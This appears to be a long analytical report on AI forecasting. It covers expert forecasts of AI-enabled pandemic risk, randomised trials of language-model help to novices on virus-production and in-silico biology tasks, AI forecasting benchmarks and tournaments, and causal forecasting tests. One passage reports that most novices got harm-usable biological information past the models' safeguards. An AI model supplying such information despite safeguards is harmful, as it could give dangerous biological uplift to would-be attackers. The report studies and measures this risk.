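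The forecasters were therefore wrong by at least five years about something that happened within months, an extreme case of a common tendency to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks models have probably also reached another of its thresholds, which involves long written answers about biological threats. A government that planned to require screening once a model passed the virology test would have believed it had until the next decade to write the law.

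The error also affects the baseline forecast of 0.3%, because it averages over futures in which a model passes the test by early 2026 and futures in which none does. If the risk is 1.5% when a model passes, the baseline can be 0.3% only if the chance of a pass is at most 20% (0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%). An expert who held both views and then heard about o3 should have raised the baseline to 1.5%. TIME drew this conclusion in its headline, *Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict*.

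However, later forecasters don't seem to have made that update. The institute surveyed 77 people no earlier than August 2025, at least four months after o3 matched the virologists, and their median was still 0.3%. They may have been a more sceptical group. They may also have counted on safeguards that AI companies had introduced, since the first study's experts had put the risk with strong safeguards at only 0.4%. Or people may expect a test result to change their minds and then find, once it arrives, that little else in the world has changed. The institute told TIME that it planned to ask the original experts again, which would help to separate these explanations.

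### A trial with 153 novices

A model can answer questions about laboratory work without being much help to a novice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a study for the non-profit Active Site, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much models help novices. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

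For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together represent the process of making a virus. They had the equipment and materials but almost no instructions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group anyone was in. Success required completing all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did so (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with language models (5.2%).

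Because assignment was random, the trial measured a causal effect. It also let the institute check forecasts within months on a question related to catastrophic risk, which is rarely possible. Before the results were known, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the success rate in each group.

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
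| Median superforecaster | 8% (1.4 points too high) | 16% (10.8 too high) |
| Median virologist | 30% (23.4 too high) | 40% (34.8 too high) |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% (5.4 too high) | 27% (21.8 too high) |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert's forecast fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The superforecasters were almost exactly right about the internet group. They predicted that 8% would succeed, or about six of 76 people, and five did. But they expected language models to double the success rate, to about 12 of the 77 people in the language-model group, and only four succeeded. If the true rate had been 16%, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in 280.

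The virologists made the worst forecasts, although they knew the most about the work. Perhaps people who have done something for years forget how hard it was to learn. The researchers made a similar mistake when they planned the trial, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would succeed. They were too pessimistic about growing human cells, which more than half of the internet group managed, and too optimistic about the other two tasks.

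This was a single trial, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, so there is too little evidence to conclude that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject. When the institute resampled the answers, the superforecasters came out lowest, the biosecurity experts next and the virologists highest in a little over three-quarters of the samples. Parry and colleagues also scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers, using a rule that rewards ranges that are both narrow and correct. Of the 15 best forecasters, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists.

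The trial also gives stronger evidence that the forecasters misjudged how many people would succeed than that they misjudged the effect of language models. With only nine successes in total, the true ratio of the two success rates could lie anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. That range includes both the doubling implied by the superforecasters' medians and the 2.25-fold increase implied by the whole sample's medians. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

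Some results suggest that the models helped somewhat. Hong and colleagues estimate that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, in an analysis that combined all the tasks and that they chose after seeing the data. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more of the people with models succeeded than of those without. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

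The virologists' medians of 30% and 40% were far too high, but they imply a ratio of 1.33, which is closer to the estimate of 1.42 than the superforecasters' ratio of 2. A forecaster can badly misjudge how hard a task is and still have a reasonable idea of how much a tool will help with it. Someone deciding whether to release the tool needs both the starting rate and the ratio, because the same ratio adds many more people who can do the task when the starting rate is 30% than when it is 7%.

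### How the result changed the forecasts of risk

Active Site wanted forecasters to state in advance how different results would change their risk estimates. The median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 if 5% of participants succeeded at the core tasks, and 1.3% if half did. The 1.3% figure is close to that of the first study, in which the median expert gave 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza virus.

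Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, slightly below what the forecasters had earlier predicted for a 5% success rate. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is 2,500 fewer expected deaths a year. The trial may not have caused the whole drop, because the forecasters had also seen three months of news and one another's predictions.

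Parry and colleagues report that the risk estimates fell within a much narrower range in the second survey. The narrowing is encouraging if the trial settled a factual dispute, but people who see one another's answers tend to move towards the middle whether or not it is right.

The trial may not have settled the main dispute, because the 15 forecasters who predicted its result most accurately still disagreed about the risk. Before they saw the result, the middle half of their risk estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, with a median of 0.18%, and eight of them didn't change their estimate afterwards. If people disagreed about the risk mainly because they disagreed about what novices can do, these forecasters should have given similar estimates. Their disagreement must have been largely about other matters, such as how many people would want to start an epidemic and how often an attempt would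 succeed, which no laboratory trial can measure.

The virology test and the trial seem to support different estimates of risk. By the first study's forecasts, the risk is 1.5% if a model matches top virologists, but 0.3% if about 5% of novices succeed. For the danger from novices, the trial deserves more weight because it measured what people managed to do. A rough calculation from its results suggests that access to models changed the success rate by between −9 and +6 percentage points. Mid-2025 models are therefore unlikely to have reached Righetti's threshold of enabling an extra 10% of science graduates to make influenza virus, though the trial used separate, simplified tasks. The virology test may still be the better indicator of the danger from trained people, who were not included in the trial and who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

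### What the trial says about newer models

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. The participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and some had never sent a model a picture of their work. Since then, developers have produced specialised biology systems that make fewer errors, and people are getting more practice with AI. Other features of the trial could bias the result in either direction. An attacker could spend years on the work instead of eight weeks, but would have to find the materials and set up a laboratory, which Active Site did for its participants.

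A second experiment, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect without using better models. It gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken without AI, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

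The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which participants in the laboratory trial could also use, so the kind of task probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Novices can pass on a model's answer to a written question, and Zhang and colleagues found that the models often did better alone than with a novice's help. In a laboratory, a novice still has to carry out the advice and notice when something looks wrong. A company that measures the danger of its models only with written tests could therefore greatly overestimate how much they help novices in a laboratory. However, models that could watch and correct somebody's work might quickly become as helpful there as they are on written tests.

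Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards. The 0.4% forecast in the first study assumed effective protection against jailbreaks, so it does not apply to models with safeguards like those of mid-2025.

In the second survey, forecasters predicted what would happen if Active Site repeated its trial with newer models. Their median prediction for the group with language models was a success rate of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of them gave between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, a narrow range given that most of them could not yet have seen the models. They had overestimated the first result and may now have overcorrected. If the effect were large, with 25% of people with models succeeding and 5% of those without, their median forecast of an outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to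 0.7%.

Nobody has published such a repeat. It would need to be larger than the original, because in a group of 77 people with a true success rate of 7%, the number who succeed could easily range from two to ten. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. A smaller trial could detect a jump to 25%, but would probably miss the gradual rise that the forecasters expect.

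## AI forecasting systems against the best human forecasters

A company with a new model may want dozens of forecasts within days, much faster than surveys like those on biological risk allow. Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week to produce it, according to Hindustan Times, while the start-up FutureSearch sells an AI forecast for a few dollars and delivers it in ten minutes. In 2026, several AI forecasting systems came close to the best human forecasters in public contests, though people disagree about how strong this evidence is.

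### From a question to a probability

Most AI forecasters rely on a **scaffold**, the program that guides the model through its research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* shows FutureSearch's system forecasting whether a new philanthropic project to end colds and other respiratory infections would succeed, which the blog's author, Scott Alexander, wanted to know. Systems like this typically go through five steps.

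1. The user states the question precisely enough for someone to settle it. Alexander asked for the chance that the rate of colds would fall by half by 2040.
2. The system divides up the research and searches for evidence. Within two minutes, FutureSearch's system had started three subagents (separate runs of a model, each with its own task) and read 16 websites. It was also looking into whether a standard for cleaning indoor air could spread to ordinary homes.
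3. It looks for a base rate and for reasons to depart from it. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and researchers have tried for 50 years to make a vaccine without success. The project's own plan puts its first products at least five to seven years away.
4. It produces a probability, usually several times and often with different models.
5. It combines these probabilities into one and may adjust the result to correct for past errors.

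FutureSearch's system took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance, citing 212 sources. A system from another start-up, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the ambiguous wording.

The agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody can check the answer until 2040, and all three could have made the same mistake. One of FutureSearch's reasons was that the United States doesn't routinely count colds across its whole population, so it might be impossible to prove that they had halved. If there were a 10% chance that colds will halve and a 70% chance that anyone could then prove it, the right answer to the question as worded would be 7%, but a donor to the project would want to know the 10%.

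Metaculus publishes the instructions it gives its own bots (its word for AI forecasters). Before stating a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes. Metaculus also tells the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible advice for most questions. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as No.

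Each of these bots forecasts a question five times and submits a combined figure. If the five answers are 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 30%, the mean is 11.2% and the median is 7%. The median is probably better if the 30% came from a run that misread a news story.

Some developers then recalibrate the result. They check how often events happened when their system gave them, say, 70%, and fit a correction. A common one is

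ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the system's probability, q is the corrected one, and a and b come from questions that have already resolved. If the system has been too timid, b is greater than 1. With a = 0 and b = 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%.

This correction can improve scores on ordinary questions but still be dangerous when forecasting rare disasters. The same values of a and b turn a 1% risk into 0.1%, though the data used to choose them may include hardly any events that rare. Other developers set a minimum probability so that one overconfident mistake can't ruin their score. A 2% minimum would raise the 0.1% to 2%. A company that uses an AI forecaster for small risks should therefore ask for the probability before and after any adjustment.

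### The record on ForecastBench

The institute that surveyed forecasters about biological risk also runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI systems answer 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the test. Half the questions are "dataset" questions, which software generates from published statistics, such as whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are "market" questions from forecasting and betting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Both halves count equally towards the overall score.

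Because contestants answer different questions, the institute adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the score the market price would have earned. Suppose the price implies a 30% chance of an event, and the event happens. The price scores 0.7² = 0.49, and a forecaster who said 40% scores 0.6² = 0.36. The forecaster's adjusted score is −0.13, which means the forecast beat the price. If the price had been 98%, even a perfect forecast would have beaten it by only 0.0004. For dataset questions, the institute estimates difficulty from how well different forecasters did.

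In October 2025, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The superforecasters were therefore 68% of the way from 0.25 to a perfect score, and GPT-4.5 was 60% of the way. The median member of the public ranked 22nd, down from second a year earlier. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and Bastani and colleagues projected that they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

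Some of GPT-4.5's success came from copying market prices. The institute had included a recent market price in the prompt for each market question, and GPT-4.5 submitted exactly that price for 26 of 122 questions. Half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price.

The present dispute began in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system, the best of them, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for the other systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests failed to find a difference in accuracy,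 but they don't show that there isn't one.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first time a named AI system had done so. On dataset questions, 17 AI submissions were ahead in preliminary results. Such early leads can disappear. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models were ahead in March 2026, but three had fallen back by mid-April as more questions resolved.

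### Metaculus's tournaments and the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus compares bots with people who answer the same questions at nearly the same time. Its spring 2026 tournament had 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares by mid-March. Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters for their past accuracy, and they answered 99 of the questions. They had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots had to answer in the last hour and a half and couldn't see what the professionals had said.

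Metaculus used the other questions to pick the ten best bots, so it didn't select bots that had merely been lucky on the 99. It then combined each team's forecasts and compared the two teams. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(b / p),

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals gave it 70%, the bots score −15.4. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

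| Season | Bots' average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome roughly 82% as much probability as the professionals did. By spring 2026, they gave it 99% as much. The uncertainty range for that season's score runs from −4.87 to 2.37. Even at the bottom of that range, the bots would typically give the actual outcome a probability of about 76% when the professionals gave it 80%.

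*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports an even closer result for summer, but the change since spring is well within what chance could produce. Individual professionals would have taken nine of the top ten places on a combined leaderboard in spring, but took six in summer, including the top four.

Better models account for much of the bots' improvement. In all eight cases where Metaculus ran the same model with more and less reasoning, the version that reasoned more did better. The scaffolds have probably improved too, because Metaculus's best bot with a simple prompt came second out of 96 in mid-2025, but a bot of the same kind came 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Changing the search service made no clear difference.

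The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to anyone, with about fifty questions over four months. Entrants earn the most points by staying close to the right answer for the longest time, which may favour bots because they can easily revise every forecast each day. AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Cup that ended in September 2026. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave only a 15% chance that a bot would win. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, told reporters he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

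The Cup attracted more attention than the tournaments with professionals, but it is weaker evidence about the best human forecasters, who don't necessarily enter. Luck also matters a lot over fifty questions. Only two of the ten best humans in the spring Cup were in the top ten partway through the summer one, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped from the top ten to 40th. The lead was also fairly narrow, with a bot first on 661 points and a human second on 621 in a 20 August leaderboard reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close.

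### Is the parity real?

Good Judgment's objections to ForecastBench are mostly sound, although the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in denying that AI has caught up. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and have answered different questions since. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, under time pressure and with little chance to update their forecasts. Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16 people to a question and lets them discuss it, and a randomised trial found that teams forecast better than individuals.

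The human sample is also rather small. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) counts 39 superforecasters, with forecasts on 521 dataset questions and 57 market questions that have resolved. Because the two question types have equal weight, each market question affects the superforecasters' overall score about nine times as much as each dataset question.

Metaculus's tournaments avoid several of these problems, because its professionals answer new questions each season, can discuss them, and compete against current bots. Yet the professionals no longer have a clear lead. In July 2026 Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that professionals had won every season "by a large margin". That was true of the results then available, but *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results less than six weeks later. An out-of-date human baseline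 therefore can't be the main reason AI systems look nearly as good as top forecasters.

The objection about time horizons is harder to answer. ForecastBench includes questions that run for up to ten years, but those that have resolved are mostly the shortest, and more of them are dataset questions than market questions. Metaculus's tournament questions all resolve within months. Some of ForecastBench's market questions are also less demanding than their name suggests. Good Judgment cites the question of whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which depends as much on climate data as on judgement about world events.

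Good Judgment also suspects that top systems repeat market prices. Dominus tested whether each of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had done better than the market price. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 had done significantly worse and none had done significantly better.

The correction matters because some forecasters will beat the price by luck. Ninety of the 527 had results consistent with being as good as the price, and if none of the 90 had a real advantage, about two would still pass an uncorrected test. Two did pass, Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Dominus argues that these two should be considered separately because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Taken alone, both results are fairly strong (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters), so both probably have a little information that the market price doesn't reflect.

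The test compared the 442 with the price on the day of the deadline, although Dominus describes them as having done worse than the price they were shown. The price in the prompt was from ten days before the deadline and was less accurate (a Brier score of 0.084 instead of 0.077), so a system that copied it would have lost. By Dominus's count, 69 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored better than the older price would have, though some of them may have been lucky. The institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right comparison because these systems have tools and can look it up.

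Another result from the same analysis is more worrying for a company with an unusual question. The institute runs basic models, without access to news, on the same questions with and without the market price. On its scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecaster | Typical score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Basic models without the price | 51.5 |
| Basic models with the price | 68.1 |
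| The price in the prompt, copied exactly | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the basic models did hardly better than someone who knows nothing. Cassi's system might do better, since the basic models couldn't search, but nobody has published a test of it with the price hidden. The superforecasters also saw the prices. A board asking about its own unreleased model would have no market price to provide.

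The table also can't be compared directly with older ones. In April 2026 Good Judgment reported that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. Their score has since fallen to 75.6 although their forecasts haven't changed, because the institute's scale moves as the whole pool of questions gets harder. When both sets of figures are converted back to adjusted Brier scores, the superforecasters stay at −0.017 while the best AI system improves from about +0.003 to −0.022, so the AI gain isn't just an effect of the changing scale.

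The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI matched the market but did not beat it, and by its own explanations it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment adds that its superforecasters gave a 100% chance of the rate cut in September 2025, when the market's probability was in the low 90s. They were right, but if the market stood at 92%, their Brier score was only 0.0064 better than the market's. A forecaster needs many such decisions to show that the extra confidence reflects skill.

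Betting profits are some evidence that AI systems can forecast better than the market, but they may also reflect which bets a system chooses and how quickly it finds them. One of Preseen's founders used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A trader can choose to bet only where a price looks wrong, whereas ForecastBench scores a system on every question. A bot can also check hundreds of markets before anyone else gets to them. When Alexander asked the founder whether he could do it again, he said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money.

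The institute stated most of the limits of its claim in the original announcement. It warned that comparing today's systems with people from 2024 gets less reliable over time, that the results could shift as more questions resolve, and that they supported parity more than AI superiority. It planned a new round with superforecasters and new types of question for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that another round of the same design would only provide a newer comparison that would also go out of date. It would prefer a continuing contest with updates, longer horizons and questions chosen by real decision-makers.

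Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, argue that much of the remaining error in forecasting is unavoidable, so AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at predicting geopolitical events. If they are right, the bots have caught up because there is little room left to improve. But the near-equal scores in the summer tournament are also consistent with the bots being about to pull ahead.

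### When a backtest gives away the answer

Developers can backtest a system, change its instructions and try again without waiting for a contest to end. But Paleka and colleagues (2025) warn that answers can leak into such tests in at least three ways.

- The model may have learned the outcome in training. Telling it to forget what it knows doesn't reliably work.
- A search can return later information. An article from March may carry a list of headlines from June, or a search engine may have the wrong date for a page.
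- The choice of questions can reveal the outcome. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects questions that have already resolved, and one asks whether a certain company will go bankrupt before 2040. If the answer is already known, it must be Yes, because a No would have to wait until 2040.

Even a small leak of answers into a backtest can make an AI system falsely appear to match the best human forecasters. In a backtest on two rounds of ForecastBench, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.108, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. If its true score were also 0.111, seeing the answers to only about 3% of the questions would be enough to bring it to 0.108. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results. They couldn't rule out an effect on the comparison, since a system may read dozens of results per question.

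Repeated backtesting causes another problem, even when nothing leaks. A developer who tries 200 versions of a prompt on the same old questions will find one that happens to do unusually well on them, and may mistake this for skill. Developers can guard against this by setting some questions aside until the end, or by entering a live tournament, as several of these developers have done.

### People and AI forecasting together

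A company doesn't have to choose between people and AI. Let f be a human forecast, g an AI forecast and o the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The Brier score of their average is

((f + g)/2 − o)² = ½(f − o)² + ½(g − o)² − ¼(f − g)².

The first two terms are the average of the two separate scores. The third is a bonus that grows as the forecasters disagree more. If they are equally accurate, averaging can only help, and it helps most when they often disagree. If one is clearly worse, the bonus may not make up for its lower accuracy.

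In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench and the AI scored 0.101, where lower is better. The average of these scores is 0.091, so combining the two forecasts beats the superforecasters alone only if the bonus from disagreement exceeds 0.010. That requires the forecasts to differ by about 20 percentage points on a typical question. Adding human judgement to a good AI forecast can likewise make it worse when the people are the weaker forecasters.

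Similarly, combining more bots can make the forecast worse. In the summer tournament, the ten best bots together scored −0.26 against the professionals, but all 274 bots together scored −12.08, evidently because the weaker bots added more error than useful disagreement.

The best evidence that AI helps people forecast comes from an experiment with 991 participants. Those who could consult an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model, made forecasts that were 24–28% more accurate than those of participants without it. The experiment doesn't show that people with an assistant forecast better than a good AI forecaster alone. That comparison matters more now that the best systems rival professionals.

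Human and AI forecasting are already hard to separate. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, takes his company's AI's view into account as he would another professional's. He thinks people are still better at forecasting several years ahead, but says good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly. Many human forecasters also use AI for research, so the accuracy of the professionals in Metaculus's tournaments may be due partly to it.

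People may also be more useful for choosing questions than for adjusting an AI system's forecasts. When Good Judgment had AI systems write forecasting questions, the drafts relied on data that didn't exist, had ambiguous resolution rules and missed the political context. Toby Shevlane, Mantic's co-founder, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can now write their own questions. Even if they do it well, a board would still have to tell an outside system which facts would change its mind.

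### From contest questions to a release decision

Many of the smaller questions that a board faces before a release resemble those that AI forecasters answer well. Examples include whether a named rival will launch a model this month, whether a regulator will open an inquiry before the end of the quarter, and how many serious software flaws researchers will disclose in the next 30 days. These questions resolve soon, have plenty of precedents and depend largely on public information. At FutureSearch's price of $8 per question, a company could ask a hundred every week for about $42,000 a year. The same amount might buy four forecasts from human superforecasters.

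The board's main question differs from traditional forecasting questions in almost every respect. It asks about a rare disaster over the next year, involving a model that nobody outside the company has used, and the most important evidence is in confidential test results. The company could show those results to an AI forecaster running on its own computers more easily than it could give them to a market, but no contest has measured how well AI forecasters use such evidence. The board also needs to know what releasing the model would cause, and its question is about AI itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* treats forecasting causal effects and forecasting AI as open problems, and argues that researchers now need to find out how quickly accuracy declines as questions become less traditional.

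Metaculus's formula, like the Brier score, hardly penalises errors about small risks. Suppose the true chance of an incident is 1%, the professionals forecast 1%, and a bot forecasts 2%. If no incident happens, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.98 / 0.99), or about −1 point, which is smaller than the average gap in spring 2026. But if an incident costs $1 billion, the error would double the expected damage in the board's calculation from $10 million to $20 million.

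Alexander had the same difficulty when he asked about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. He was dismayed, because his allies were putting money and energy into such a treaty, but he decided that these systems probably aren't good at this kind of question. He may be right, though he admits that he rejected their advice the first time it seriously challenged his views. Even the choice between the two forecasts matters to someone funding the campaign, since a treaty with a 2.2% chance is worth more than twice as much effort as one with a 1% chance. The systems' records on car deliveries and interest rates can't show which forecast to use.

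## AI systems on "what if" questions

A board choosing between release and delay needs a conditional forecast for each option, including the one it won't take. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. They seemed not to fully understand what a condition was.

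The institute doesn't appear to have published the test, so outsiders can't see which models it used or how large the gap was. Experts there expect conditional forecasting to improve gradually as models get better. They think AI systems are still worse at it than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how the systems compare with an average smart person. The institute is preparing a benchmark to measure this but doesn't seem to have released any results yet.

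### A pause that seems to cause disasters

A model can understand a condition perfectly and still mislead a decision-maker. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* uses the example of a policymaker deciding whether to back a law pausing frontier AI training. Asked for the chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion of damage, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave 62% if the United States passed a pause before the end of 2026 and 8% if it didn't.

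Claude Opus 5 gave the pause only a 1.5% chance. It reasoned that Congress would pass one so quickly only after a great shock, which would probably involve damage on this scale. It didn't think the pause itself would cause the damage. The invented figures below reproduce its answers.

| | Shock | No shock |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this situation | 3% | 97% |
| Chance that Congress passes a pause | 45% | 0.15% |
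| Risk of damage with a pause | 68% | 6% |
| Risk of damage without a pause | 72% | 7% |

In this example, a pause lowers the risk whether or not there has been a shock. But nine out of ten pauses follow a shock, so the conditional forecasts are 62% with a pause and 8% without one. The causal forecasts are 7.9% with a pause and 9% without one. A policymaker who mistook the model's conditional forecasts for the effect of the law would oppose a law that lowers the risk.

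### A saved game played twice

In June 2026, Lee and colleagues released ForecastBench-Sim, a simulated-world test that uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. A test of a causal forecast has five steps.

1. Computer players play the game to turn 60, and the researchers save it.
2. Software writes a report on the state of the game, with tables of each civilisation's money, cities, territory and technology, a list of recent events, and sometimes maps.
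3. An AI forecaster reads the report and answers questions about later turns, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.
4. The researchers copy the saved game and change one thing. They tell the forecaster about the change and ask again.
5. The computer plays on from the altered copy, and the researchers score the forecasts against what happens there.

The same game can supply answers for all three kinds of forecast.

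| Forecast | How the game supplies the answer | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y) | The saved game continues unchanged | 4,655 yes-or-no questions, answered by 30 models |
| P(Y given X) | Researchers collect many games and count how often Y happens in those where X happens | Not yet released |
| P(Y given do(X)) | Researchers impose X on the saved game and let it continue | Trials of two changes |

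Without the middle row, the benchmark can't test whether a model can tell a correlation from an effect, which is the distinction that matters in the pause example.

The two changes were switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. The second is a large gift, since the richest civilisation in one sample game had only 455 gold at turn 60. Lee and colleagues measure the **intervention gain**, which is how much closer a forecast comes to the outcome in the altered game once the forecaster knows about the change. With the Brier score as the measure of error, the gain is

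(f − y)² − (g − y)²,

where f is the original forecast, g is the forecast made with knowledge of the change, and y is the outcome in the altered game, counted as 1 or 0. Suppose a model gives a civilisation a 40% chance of reaching some level of wealth, then raises this to 55% when it learns about the gold. If the civilisation gets there, the gain is 0.6² − 0.45² = 0.1575.

All nine models in the comparison had a positive average gain, from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold, so they evidently made some use of the information. But a gain of this size doesn't show that a model estimated the effect correctly. Suppose an event has a 40% chance in the original game and a 42% chance after the change, and a model forecasts 20% and then 35%. Its expected gain is 0.22² − 0.07² = 0.0435, which is within both reported ranges, although it forecast a 15-point increase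 and the true increase is 2 points. Most of the gain comes from correcting a bad baseline forecast. A board would want to know how well models predict the difference between the two games.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the word "if" alone changed a model's forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing. With the real switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360. They conclude that the model responded to the content of the change, not just the wording. That seems right, but 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Opus 4.5 wasn't one of the nine models with positive gains, though it may still have had one if its original forecasts would have done even worse in the altered games.

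Forecasts were also worse for more distant events. On ordinary yes-or-no questions, the nine models' average Brier score was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns. The last two scores are worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. The models made almost no mistakes when asked about facts in the reports, so they weren't misreading them.

Lee and colleagues call the causal part of their work "demonstrations rather than a fully powered intervention benchmark". The computer players also follow fixed rules, whereas a rival company can change its strategy when it sees what the board has done. The method's main advantage is that researchers can replay the same position as often as they like, so they could easily collect the roughly 1,900 decisions needed to tell a 13% risk from a 9% risk.

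### Predicting the results of real trials

Researchers can also test causal forecasts in the real world, because economists often publish detailed plans for randomised trials before they have the results. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave AI models such plans and compared their forecasts with the published results. The studies, all but a few of them randomised, covered subjects such as school phone bans, help for job seekers and savings in Kenya. She used 1,459 questions from 36 papers with no known findings released before 2026. The models had no internet access.

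The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, after its training data ended. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. If pupils' test scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, this is a median error of about one point in predicting the effect of a teaching method.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
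| Always predicting no effect | 0.040 |

Astra's squared error was therefore 47% lower than if it had always predicted no effect. These figures give each paper equal weight. If each question counts equally instead, Astra's advantage falls to 36%.

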